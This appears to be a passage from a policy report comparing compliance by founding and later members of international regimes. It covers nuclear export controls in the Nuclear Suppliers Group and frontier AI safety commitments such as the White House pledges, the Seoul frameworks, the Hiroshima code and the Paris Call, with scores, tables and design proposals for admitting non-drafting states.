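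All three governments still sympathize somewhat with the developing countries that call the group a cartel. Maletta and colleagues report that South Africa regularly calls for balance between the NPT's aims and that Argentina and Brazil said much the same when they chaired the group. Brazil has also refused to sign an additional protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access. In 2011 the group made such a protocol a condition for buying enrichment and reprocessing technology, but it accepted regional inspection arrangements, like the one between Argentina and Brazil, as an alternative. A state that joins late can therefore shape the next rule to suit itself, as France and West Germany did with the first.

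China's controls changed far more than the founders' did, and most of the change came before it joined. According to Huang's *Bridging the gap* (2012), a study for the British government, China sold missiles to Saudi Arabia in the 1980s and supplied missile technology to Pakistan and Syria with little regard for export rules. In 1995 a Chinese state company sold Pakistan thousands of ring magnets for enrichment centrifuges. The following year, under American pressure, China promised not to help nuclear plants that were not under inspection.

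A 1994 trade law gave the Chinese government explicit power to control exports, and detailed lists followed between 1997 and 2002. Lucas's *China Enters the Nuclear Suppliers Group* describes a government policy paper from December 2003, five months before the group admitted China, that promised to replace administrative orders with controls based on law. This sequence fits the argument for entry conditions, but foreign sanctions and China's wish for a better reputation also played a part. China also wrote missile controls that closely followed the missile group's guidelines, though that group has never admitted it.

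Huang found that Chinese enforcement lagged behind the law, and he considered this normal for a country at an early stage. His study deals mainly with missiles, arms and chemicals, so it is only indirect evidence about nuclear goods.

### What the scores measure

Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2024), in *The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024*, compare the export controls of 200 countries and territories. They work at the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington. They score each government's international commitments, laws, enforcement, ability to monitor trade and controls on financing, using 104 indicators and data from 2022 and 2023. The maximum total is 1,300, and a country can score below zero.

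The table shows the averages of their scores for the 48 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Drafting states are those whose governments had joined the talks by 1978. Russia is counted in place of the Soviet Union, and the Czech Republic and Slovakia are both counted in place of Czechoslovakia. High-income countries are those the World Bank classified as such in 2023.

| Members | Number | Total (of 1,300) | Laws (of 200) | Enforcement (of 400) |
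|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting states, high income | 14 | 1,008 | 196 | 331 |
| Later members, high income | 22 | 979 | 197 | 316 |
| Later members, lower income | 11 | 754 | 187 | 194 |
| Russia | 1 | 464 | 188 | −105 |

Across all income levels, the drafting states score 971 points and the later joiners 904. Among rich countries, the gap falls to less than 30 points, about 2 per cent of the maximum, and the two groups' laws are equally good. Drafting states do slightly better on enforcement, but Latvia, which joined in 1997, has the highest enforcement score in the index.

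The same comparison is not possible among poorer members, because Russia is the only drafting state that is not high-income. Russia scores well below most later members of similar wealth. Much of that gap probably reflects the war in Ukraine, during which Russia has relied on smuggled foreign components. Ukraine and Belarus also have very low enforcement scores.

Argentina has 749 points, Brazil 793 and South Africa 878. For enforcement, they score between 264 and 282, not far below Switzerland's 288. Argentina's total is low mainly because it gets only 65 of the 400 points for financing controls, which the group's guidelines do not cover. China gets 197 points for its laws, the same as Sweden, but 58 for enforcement, the largest gap between law and practice among the later members not caught up in the war.

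States do not seem to need membership to score well. Singapore is neither a member nor an adherent, and it ranks fifth in the world. The United Arab Emirates, an adherent, ranks above Poland, which helped write the 1978 text. Singapore and the Emirates are both trading hubs that could lose a great deal of business if Western suppliers stopped trusting them. Pakistan, another adherent, gets 196 points for its laws and 126 for enforcement, so adherence alone is a poor guide to practice.

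The scores are a better guide to a country's systems for catching smugglers than to its government's own decisions. A government can run excellent customs checks and still approve a disputed reactor sale. Albright and colleagues also chose the weight of each part, and financing and enforcement together make up more than 60 per cent of the total. Different weights would change many rankings, but not the similarity between the two groups' laws.

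### Power, opportunity and secrecy

Most members could not have broken the rules in the way Russia and China allegedly did, because they have no reactors to sell. A fair comparison includes only the members that have sold complete reactors abroad, or seriously tried to, since 1992. There are about nine: Argentina, Canada, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States.

Six of the nine states on the list founded the group and three joined later. If the American exemption for India counts as a departure from the full-scope rule alongside the Russian and Chinese sales, two of the six founders and one of the three later members departed from it, a third in each case. Departures track power much more closely than date of joining. Three of the four permanent members of the UN Security Council on the list departed from the rule, and none of the other five states did. Canada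 and Japan, both founders, signed nuclear agreements with India only after the exemption, as did South Korea.

If the three departures had fallen on the nine states at random, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be about one in 21. If the exemption is not counted as a departure, because all the members approved it, the chance rises to one in six. Both calculations overstate the support for the theory, because it was based on the same few cases.

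Power also cannot be the whole explanation. The United States and the Soviet Union were at their strongest during the Cold War, yet they cooperated on nuclear exports throughout it. An American participant told Hibbs that the two sides had an understanding to keep their politics out of the group. Each watched its own allies, and they shared intelligence about South Africa's weapons programme. The disputes began in the 1990s, when Russia started to use the group to pursue separate interests, and multiplied after 2000, when suppliers expected a boom in reactor sales. The large states departed from the rule once they had something to gain, and they were too powerful for anyone to penalize them. The American retreat from bribery enforcement in 2025 followed the same pattern.

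Even then, Russia and China did not reject the rule. They claimed to fall within its exceptions, and the United States got the members' consent. This suggests that the guidelines have some influence on powerful states, though perhaps only enough to make them look for an excuse. Russia can still block any change to the control lists because the group works by consensus, but the members agreed on updates to both lists in July 2023, more than a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

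The record is also biased towards large states because their sales are easier to see. Satellites can photograph a reactor under construction, but if a small state licensed a few vacuum pumps for the wrong buyer, the public would probably never find out. The Nuclear Suppliers Group neither collects nor publishes figures on the licences its members approve or refuse, according to Maletta and colleagues. The Zangger Committee's members report their exports to one another once a year in confidence. The European Union publishes more than most, but it does not break down refusals by type of goods, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 813 dual-use export licences its members refused in 2022 were for nuclear items.

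## Frontier AI safety commitments: who wrote them and how later signers did

The rules on frontier AI are much newer than those on bribery, hacking and nuclear exports, and companies rather than states made most of the commitments. There seems to be no count of what each state has done under the AI rules. The closest direct evidence compares companies that agreed to a text at the outset with companies that signed it later. The later signers have the weaker record, but they differ from the first signers in size and in what they sell. Several of the first signers have also since weakened their own commitments.

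| Instrument | Who wrote it | Who joined later | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | The US government, with seven American companies | Eight companies in September 2023, Apple in July 2024 | Nobody |
| Hiroshima code of conduct, October 2023 | The G7 | Dozens of supporting governments | Companies report on themselves |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Britain and South Korea, with 16 companies | Four companies in February 2025 | Nobody |
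| Council of Europe AI convention, September 2024 | 57 states and the EU | Nobody yet | The parties, once it takes effect |
| Summit declarations, Paris 2025 and Delhi 2026 | The host and the governments attending | | Nobody |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | France, with the first signers | Open to new signers | Nobody yet |

Governments have published little about whose wording survived in these texts, so the table treats everyone who agreed to a text when it first appeared as one of its writers.

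### Sixteen companies and the White House

In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Among other things, the companies promised to have testers probe their models for dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to share information about risks, and to publish what their models can and cannot do. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft.

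The White House changed the text slightly for the eight companies that signed in September. The July version covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market, which few of the newcomers were likely to build. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signer's own best one. The newcomers therefore got terms that suited them better, which rarely happens when states join a finished treaty.

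Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions that follow the original wording. One is whether the company limits model-weight access to staff who need it. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every question, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. A company got no point if the researchers could not find enough public evidence.

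The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30, and Apple lowest, with four. The table shows the averages for each group of signers, including their averages on two of the eight commitments, calculated from the same scores.

| Signers | Companies | All 30 questions | Red-teaming | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023, all | 7 | 69% | 57% | 76% |
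| July 2023, Frontier Model Forum members | 6 | 74% | 67% | 81% |
| July 2023, Inflection only | 1 | 37% | 0% | 43% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 45% | 21% | 61% |
| July 2024, Apple only | 1 | 13% | 0% | 14% |

Later signers clearly scored lower. Apple had only five months to act before the scoring, but the September group had more than 15, so lack of time doesn't explain its scores well. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July companies already worked in ways that matched the commitments, which would be a selection effect. Six of the seven July companies had published evidence of internal red-teaming, compared with only one of the eight September companies, Nvidia.

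The six highest scorers all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum publishes technical guidance, partly to help its members keep such commitments. All six also signed in July 2023, so the scores do not show how much of their lead comes from signing early and how much from being large developers with a specialist association to help them.

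Inflection, the only July signer outside the Forum, scored below the September average. Its score is hard to interpret, though, because Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024. Cohere and Stability AI, September signers that also build their own models, had scores similar to Inflection's, at 43 and 37 per cent.

Others in the September group, such as Adobe and Salesforce, mainly sell software to businesses. Wang and colleagues point out that it makes little sense to ask companies that largely don't develop models to tighten security around model weights. Most of the 16 companies scored zero on that commitment, though some may protect their weights well and prefer not to describe how.

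Public disclosure is a weak measure of most of these promises, because only one of the eight, on public reporting, requires companies to publish anything. A company could keep the other seven without publishing anything about them and score badly. The public reporting scores therefore come closest to measuring compliance, and the gap between the July and September groups on that commitment is 15 percentage points. The gap for red-teaming is 36 points. Later signers may have tested their models less, but some of the larger gap probably comes from testing that they did not write about.

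The wording also left scorers to judge what counted as meeting a commitment. The companies promised to protect children, for example, without saying how, and Wang and colleagues gave credit for any reasonable step. Salesforce said publicly that it met the commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws, but it got no point because it never specified that its reward scheme covered AI systems. The White House set up no process for checking such statements. President Trump later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but the company commitments were never formally undone.

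### Safety frameworks after Seoul

South Korea and Britain obtained a more specific promise from 16 companies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to the UK government, each company would publish a safety framework explaining how it measures the risks of its frontier models, at what threshold it would consider severe risks intolerable and how it would stay below that threshold. If those measures failed, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The thresholds were due before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

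This list was much more international than the White House one. It included Mistral from France, Cohere from Canada, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. But *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, notes that the promise drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. Outside government, those three companies come closest to having written the Seoul commitments.

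Four more companies signed on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit. MLex (2025) reported that they were Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI.

*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American research organisation that tests frontier models, lists who has published a framework. The table groups the signers according to that list as of December 2025.

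| Signers | Published a framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | 3 of 3 |
| Other original signers | 7 of 13 |
| Signers from February 2025 | 2 of 4 |
| All American signers | 9 of 11 |
| All other signers | 3 of 9 |

Ten of the 16 original signers had published a framework, compared with two of the four later signers. Four companies are too few for that difference to mean anything. Without the three companies that had frameworks before anyone asked for them, the original signers did about as well as the later ones.

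A company's home country predicts the result better than its signing date does. By Fisher's exact test, a gap as large as the one between American and other signers would arise by chance about one time in 15. Both American latecomers had published a framework, and neither Chinese latecomer had. Among the original signers, Zhipu, Mistral, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute had published nothing that METR counted. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

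The Chinese companies' record is easy to overinterpret. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave Zhipu a failing grade but noted that such scores reward self-governance and information sharing, which are far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. China also already regulated advanced AI, so its companies had less reason to write their own rules. A Chinese company may therefore follow its government's rules closely and still be missing from METR's list.

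Publishing a document is also the easiest part of the promise. When the deadline passed in February 2025, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the 16 companies had not fully kept it. *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), a press release reproduced by the Journal of Cyber Policy, lists Meta, Mistral and xAI among them.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria, many taken from older dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they acknowledge may be natural in such a young field. But they also found the wording so vague that outsiders could not predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its commitments.

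Evidence on whether companies follow their frameworks comes mostly from the companies themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) looked at five signers with frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Two had substantially implemented their frameworks, according to their survey answers, and a third was still implementing its own. The institute could not tell how far the other two had got.

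No government or international body inspects the results. Anthropic and G42 have promised to pay for outside reviews of their compliance, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). G42 did not help invent the frameworks, yet it has accepted closer scrutiny than most of the companies that did.

### The companies that promised to pause

The Seoul text commits signers, as a last resort, to stop if the risks cannot be controlled. Anthropic had already made a similar promise on its own. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed it to hold back more capable models until its safeguards were good enough, whatever its competitors were doing. Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment in version 3.0, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to February 2026, and the same list shows four later versions.

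In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). All four companies, counting DeepMind with its owner Google, were among the first signers at both the White House and Seoul, and among the six that scored best on the White House commitments.

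The two findings are consistent if some promises are harder to keep than others. A rich company can easily publish a model's limitations, but a developer that pauses while its rivals continue may lose customers, staff and investors. Downs and colleagues would expect such a promise to fail without a credible threat of punishment, and nobody could punish these companies for changing their minds. The United States retreated from foreign bribery cases in 2025 on the similar grounds that restraint helped foreign competitors.

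It is harder to say whether any company broke the Seoul commitments. Each signer sets its own thresholds and decides which safeguards are adequate, so it can rewrite its framework and still claim to follow the agreed text. Russia and China used the exceptions in the nuclear guidelines in a similar way.

Counting retreats is also unfair to founders, because a company that never promised to pause cannot withdraw that promise. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic still had the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with Cs. The three companies that failed were xAI and Mistral, which signed at Seoul on the first day, and DeepSeek, which never signed. The grades are expert judgements, and the institute that commissioned them has campaigned for a pause in building the most powerful models, so they should not be read as neutral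 measurements. But they give no evidence that being a founding signer is enough to make a company careful.

### Reporting under the Hiroshima code

The G7 governments agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, through a process that Japan had started in Hiroshima. The code's 11 actions include assessing risks, reporting incidents and sharing information. In May 2024 Japan launched a Friends Group for governments that support the process, with 49 countries and regions, most of which had no part in writing the code.

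The G7 then asked the OECD to work out how to monitor use of the code of conduct (UK government, 2024). The resulting reporting scheme opened in February 2025. Each year, a company fills in a questionnaire about its practices and attests that the answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and the OECD puts them online. The OECD does not review, screen or verify the reports, and CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that being listed is neither an endorsement nor a certificate. This monitoring is much weaker than the peer review under the Anti-Bribery Convention.

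The thirteen companies that pledged in advance to report came from only two countries. According to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025), they were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce from the United States, and Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank from Japan. Both countries helped write the code, but so did Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Italy, which had no companies on the list, so authorship alone doesn't explain which companies pledged. Japan's sponsorship of the code probably better explains why its companies outnumbered the American ones despite playing a smaller part in frontier AI.

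The OECD first published reports from 19 organisations, and the opening round eventually produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. If all 13 companies kept their pledge, the other 12 reports could have come from at most 12 more countries, which would have left most of the Friends Group without a reporting company.

That gap is in participation and is only weak evidence about compliance. The code is for organisations that develop advanced AI, and most of the supporting countries have few or none. Their governments also never promised to make companies report. A better test would compare countries with similar AI industries on the share of their developers that had filed a report and on whether the reports described real practices. Outsiders could do the first part, because the OECD's site lets readers search the reports by country.

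The OECD launched a new version of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026, designed to bring in more organisations, especially small and medium-sized firms (OECD, 2026). The OECD's next review will draw on reports received by 1 September. If participation spreads to more countries, the companies that join later will be smaller on average, and their reports will probably be less detailed for that reason alone.

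### A convention that nobody else can join yet

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is the only binding treaty among these instruments. Its parties must make sure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law at every stage, from design to retirement. According to Data Phoenix, the drafting involved all 46 Council of Europe members, the EU and 11 other states, including Canada, Japan and the United States.

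The EU, its 27 member states and 30 other states took part in drafting the convention, which opened for signature on 5 September 2024. By late October 2026, the EU and 20 of the 30 other states had signed, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. No EU member state had signed separately, and no state that was absent from the drafting had signed.

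By December 2026, 27 months after the Council of Europe's AI convention opened for signature, the EU had ratified it (on 15 May 2026) but no state had. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The Budapest Convention, which also needed five, took effect 32 months after it opened for signature.

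States that did not help write the convention can accede only by invitation, and only after it takes effect. Because the drafting states have been slow to bring it into force, other states still cannot join. Once it is in force, each party will have two years to report to the others on what it has done. These reports will be the first official record that could show whether acceding states lag behind the drafting states on AI.

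Even then, the parties will have accepted different things. The convention applies in full to public authorities, but each state chooses whether to apply its principles to private companies or take other appropriate measures. Norway declared that it would apply the principles, the EU said it would do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures. Private companies build most frontier AI, so for those systems this choice matters more than whether a state signs.

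### Declarations that change with the host

Governments have also signed a declaration at each international AI summit. These declarations contain general principles, create no legal duties and have no review system, so we can compare only who signed them.

China signed the first declaration, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, but not the one agreed in Seoul six months later, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*. It signed again in Paris in February 2025, along with about sixty other governments. The United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris, although Britain had started the series and co-hosted the Seoul meeting. The United States returned in Delhi in February 2026, where more than eighty governments, including China's, endorsed the text. India, which had no part in drafting the Budapest Convention, hosted the Delhi meeting.

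Two texts from the autumn of 2026 show how the content of a promise affects who signs it. In September, 21 countries and the European Commission issued a call for control of frontier models. Norway and Finland were listed first. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the signers wanted mandatory testing before release, outside experts with enough access to judge the risks, and perhaps a new international body to verify compliance. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

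On 9 November, President Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the softer Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Governments and companies promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings, and share information about serious incidents. Developers promised to be able to shut down their models and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The text sets no shared limit beyond which a model is too dangerous, and the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth, according to Stanciuc (2026), *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

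France, Britain and Japan all signed the Paris Call after staying out of the September call. This is the choice between depth and width that Downs and colleagues described, although a French president would probably also prefer a text he had launched himself. The American treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, nor Google and Meta, which had been among the first signers at the White House and in Seoul.

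It is hard to tell who drafted the Paris Call and who joined it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, names six states and ten companies and notes that the list remains open. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, names nine states and nine companies, adding Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone and omitting the Japanese company Sakana AI. Both versions give 9 November as the date of signing. The Canadian version lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as the urgent priorities, and the Dutch version adds verification. Neither shows whether the three extra states asked for this addition or simply accepted it.

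Some of the companies that signed the Paris Call had already made commitments in Seoul. Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI had published the frameworks they promised there. Mistral had not published its framework by December 2025, and may still not have done so when it signed the Paris Call, two and a half years after promising it.

Sierra Leone is the clearest example so far of a state that has made promises about frontier AI without having a frontier developer. It has no model to test or shut down, but under the Paris Call it can protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents and make sure its law establishes who is liable when an AI system causes large-scale damage, including cross-border damage.

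## Bringing non-drafting states into AI safety commitments

Keeping a frontier AI safety commitment would require different things of China, the United Arab Emirates and Barbados. China has companies that build advanced models, the Emirates hosts large data centres, and Barbados mostly buys AI from abroad. None of the three helped write the Hiroshima code or the Council of Europe's AI convention.

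### What each kind of state would have to do

A state with frontier developers would have to make them test their models, allow outside checks of the results and, in the worst case, stop a release. This is the most burdensome form of compliance because it can slow down companies that compete with foreign rivals. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) write in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that the most capable models come mostly from the United States and China. China is therefore the main non-drafting state with frontier developers. The United States helped write several earlier texts but is an outsider to the September 2026 call for control and the Paris Call.

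The United Arab Emirates and Malaysia host data centres for foreign companies, and Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. Because they supply AI developers, their duties would resemble those of nuclear suppliers. They would have to know their customers, notice unusually large training runs and refuse to shelter developers escaping another country's rules. Taiwan is not a UN member, so it could probably take part only as an adherent.

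A state that only uses AI would need to pass a law, name an authority that receives incident reports and help foreign investigators. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, also wants her government to be able to cut off a frontier company's models in an emergency. When an interviewer asked her at a summit in Bridgetown in November 2026 whether it should have such a "kill switch", she said yes, and that it should be a condition of the sale, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

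Most states, like Barbados, have little effect on whether frontier models are tested. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites UN figures showing that 118 of the 193 member states had taken part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives, and only seven had taken part in all of them. If all 118 signed a testing agreement and then ignored it, developers would still test nearly all frontier models. If China did the same, the untested models would be only about seven months behind the best American ones, according to the estimate used in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). Counting every state's compliance equally would therefore hide the few failures that matter.

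Still, states can change category. Schwab and colleagues treat France and Canada as having no frontier developer because Mistral and Cohere, by outside estimates, have not trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. A lower threshold would reclassify both countries. A state with no large data centre today could also have one in a few years, especially if it has no rules and its neighbours have strict ones. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) suggests that the strongest argument for wide membership is that only a global regime would be effective, partly because bad actors can move or hide their location.

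### Entry tests or open signature

The OECD's experience with bribery laws suggests that states pass laws when they must meet a test before joining. An AI agreement could use a fairly simple test. Schwab and colleagues say that a workable duty to report incidents needs an authority to report to, a definition of what triggers a report, a deadline and a penalty. An inspector could check for all four by reading the applicant's law.

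Many of the likely founders would fail that test, so newcomers would resent being held to it. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of 19 governments and the European Union, and ten of the twenty had no reporting duty. Of the 27 reporting provisions they found, only three state both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Outside the EU, no government in the sample had a binding rule in force requiring AI model developers to report serious incidents. The sample excludes the United States, where California has a law on critical safety incidents.

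Open signature brings governments in quickly. Six states were on Canada's list of Paris Call signers on 9 November 2026, and two weeks later President Macron said that 18 heads of state and government had signed. But signing can involve very little commitment. Ireland and South Africa both signed the September call, but they never ratified the Budapest Convention, which they helped to write.

Selecting members by ability tends to produce the same group that wrote the rules. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) proposes criteria such as technological capability, research infrastructure and geographical diversity for the main track of future summits. It suggests 15 states and the EU, with no state from Africa or Latin America. It might be better to let any state that only uses AI sign, and to set an entry test for states with frontier developers or large data centres, whether or not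 they helped draft the text.

### Reviewing founders and joiners alike

A peer review that covered only joiners would have missed the American retreat from bribery cases in 2025. It would also miss most frontier AI developers, including the ones that have weakened their promises to pause, because they are companies from the founding states. Reviewing founders too gives joiners a reason to accept criticism.

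AI reviewers might have little to examine. Bribery examiners can question prosecutors and read judgments, but companies hold the evidence about their AI models. Schwab and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter of the provisions on assessing large-scale AI risks required anyone to share the result with a named authority. Of the AI evaluation bodies in their sample, only the European AI Office can act on its findings. Britain's AI Security Institute tests the models that companies choose to submit. A review of Britain might therefore establish that the institute is excellent without showing whether any particular model is safe.

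Reviewing every state equally often would also waste scarce experts' time. The parties could ask every state the same questions but review those with more computing power more often, regardless of when they joined. Barbados might fill in a short questionnaire every few years, while examiners visited the United States every year.

### Money and training

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. The best argument for it is that a government cannot report an incident it doesn't recognise. The fund would also produce information that the drafting states lack. According to allAfrica, a November 2026 brief from the UN's scientific panel on AI found that models perform far worse and can be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. Developers in California have little commercial reason to test a model in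 Bajan, the creole of Barbados, so local testers would probably find failures that nobody else was looking for.

Governments may want money to use AI more than money to oversee it. Participants in the Bridgetown summit proposed shared regional pools of GPUs, the chips that run AI models, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A GPU pool could help local researchers test models, but it won't train an investigator or give a ministry the power to demand records. Donors could pay for a reporting office separately and ask how many reports it handled. Donor money would do little in the Emirates or Taiwan, which can afford their own inspectors.

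### A say in the rules

States that join an AI agreement late could soon help write most of its rules if they had the right to negotiate later protocols. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by researchers, leaves many details for governments to settle outside the main text. It compares this to the NPT, under which each country worked out its inspections with the IAEA. The Budapest Convention gives states that join later the right to negotiate protocols, and two thirds of those that acceded before its second protocol have signed that protocol.

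A government might join in order to obstruct. If the parties decided by consensus, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group does, a state that wanted to protect its own developers could block a lower testing threshold. Majority voting would prevent this, but the United States and China might refuse to join a body that could outvote them. Small states would also struggle to take part in decisions, since they would have to hire experts for the detailed work.

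A more far-reaching option is to reopen the original text. Guterres told the Delhi summit in February 2026 that the future of AI "cannot be decided by a handful of countries" (UN India, 2026). The Council of Europe's AI convention illustrates his complaint. No African state helped negotiate it. Of the states outside the Council that did, five were Latin American and the rest were rich OECD members, according to Schwab and colleagues. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the responsible committee only in 2025, after it had finished the text.

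Reopening a treaty also lets the existing parties weaken it, and parliaments that have already ratified it have to vote again. The UN cybercrime convention also suggests that taking part in drafting may lead states to sign sooner without leading them to ratify sooner. Declarations are much easier to change. The Paris Call already exists in two versions, and only France's own, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), mentions verification. If France could accept both versions in the same week, it could ask the newer signers for amendments before anyone turns the text into law.

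### Chips, models and test results

A state leading in AI may see no reason to limit itself. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) analyses the decision as a game between a leader and a state that is behind. Suppose, in a simplified version with invented numbers, that an equal agreement is worth 1 to the leader, winning the race is worth 1.5, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. The leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning if no catastrophe occurs. If the race carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, racing is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 1.5, or 0.96, and the leader should join. If the risk is 10 per cent, racing is worth 1.08 and the leader stays out, unless the other state offers concessions that raise the agreement's value above 1.08. Benefits can therefore persuade a reluctant leader to join, as well as a latecomer, but the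 leader's choice depends heavily on how dangerous it thinks the race is.

For other states, the useful benefits are chips, access to models and the results of safety tests. Chips give the most lasting influence because suppliers can stop sending them after a breach, whereas the EU could not take back membership from Hungary. But the United States and Taiwan have the most control over the supply, and neither was an early signer of the September call or the Paris Call. The Netherlands signed both and has influence because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. Rewarding a signature with chips could also help a state build a frontier developer before anyone has seen whether it enforces the rules.

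Withholding test results is a poor way to bargain with non-members. If an evaluator found that a model helped hackers break into banks, keeping the finding from non-members would leave their banks exposed. The Prime Minister of Canada's version of the Paris Call provides for a standard format and a public repository for such findings, unless they are sensitive. Non-members would benefit without joining, but access to the findings may also make it easier for them to adopt the same tests. In July 2026, Guterres said that "safety travels with the technology" when countries agree on how to test systems, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*.

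### Pressure from markets

Macron told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles before they could enter a market. This rule would apply to American and Chinese developers without their governments' agreement, much as banks put pressure on countries on the FATF's grey list. Europe has enough customers to make the threat of exclusion serious. Barbados does not, but the Caribbean states might have some influence if they bought AI services together.

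Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether this would make models safer. One side argues that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and add safety documents only for the countries that require them, since the extra paperwork costs little compared with building the model. The other side argues that the EU's code of practice for these models asks for safety measures in the model itself, so making a separate, less safe version for other markets would cost more than selling the European one everywhere. Rules about what a model can do should therefore spread more easily than documentation rules.

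Pressure also tends to fall on states that can't resist it, as the FATF's leniency towards the United States showed. If European governments enforced the Paris principles against a Malaysian data centre but excused American developers, Malaysia would have good reason to think the rules applied only to weaker states.

### What each view would choose

| Design choice | If authorship matters most | If entry conditions work | If capacity and pressure matter most |
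|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Open, with an invitation to negotiate | Strict test | Test of offices as well as laws |
| Peer review | Same rules for everyone, as a sign of equality | Continues after admission, when influence falls | Used to find weak offices and embarrass powerful states |
| Funding and training | Helps small states negotiate | Helps applicants pass the test | The main remedy for poor states |
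| Later protocols | Full rights from the first day | Rights after admission | Useful mainly to fix unclear rules |
| Reopening the text | Yes | No, since it would lower the standard | Only where rules are unworkable |
| Benefits | Shared without conditions | Held back until admission | Withdrawn after a breach |
| Market pressure | Avoided, because it breeds resentment | Used to attract applicants | Used against founders as well |

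All three views favour peer review that covers everyone, though for different reasons. They disagree most about reopening the text. Each view also suits some states better than others. Money and training should help Barbados most, while an entry test makes more sense for the Emirates, which wants chips and investment and has the officials to carry out reforms. No group of governments can impose a test on China or the United States. Those two would need to receive concessions or believe the danger was great enough to justify restraint.

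### Proposals from Bridgetown and elsewhere

On 23 November 2026, at the close of the Bridgetown summit, Guterres called on UN members to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and support so that every country could carry out the measures. The next day he told the Security Council that companies had to be held accountable too, and compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Guterres cannot make governments negotiate and leaves office at the end of December, so the plan depends on governments and his successor.

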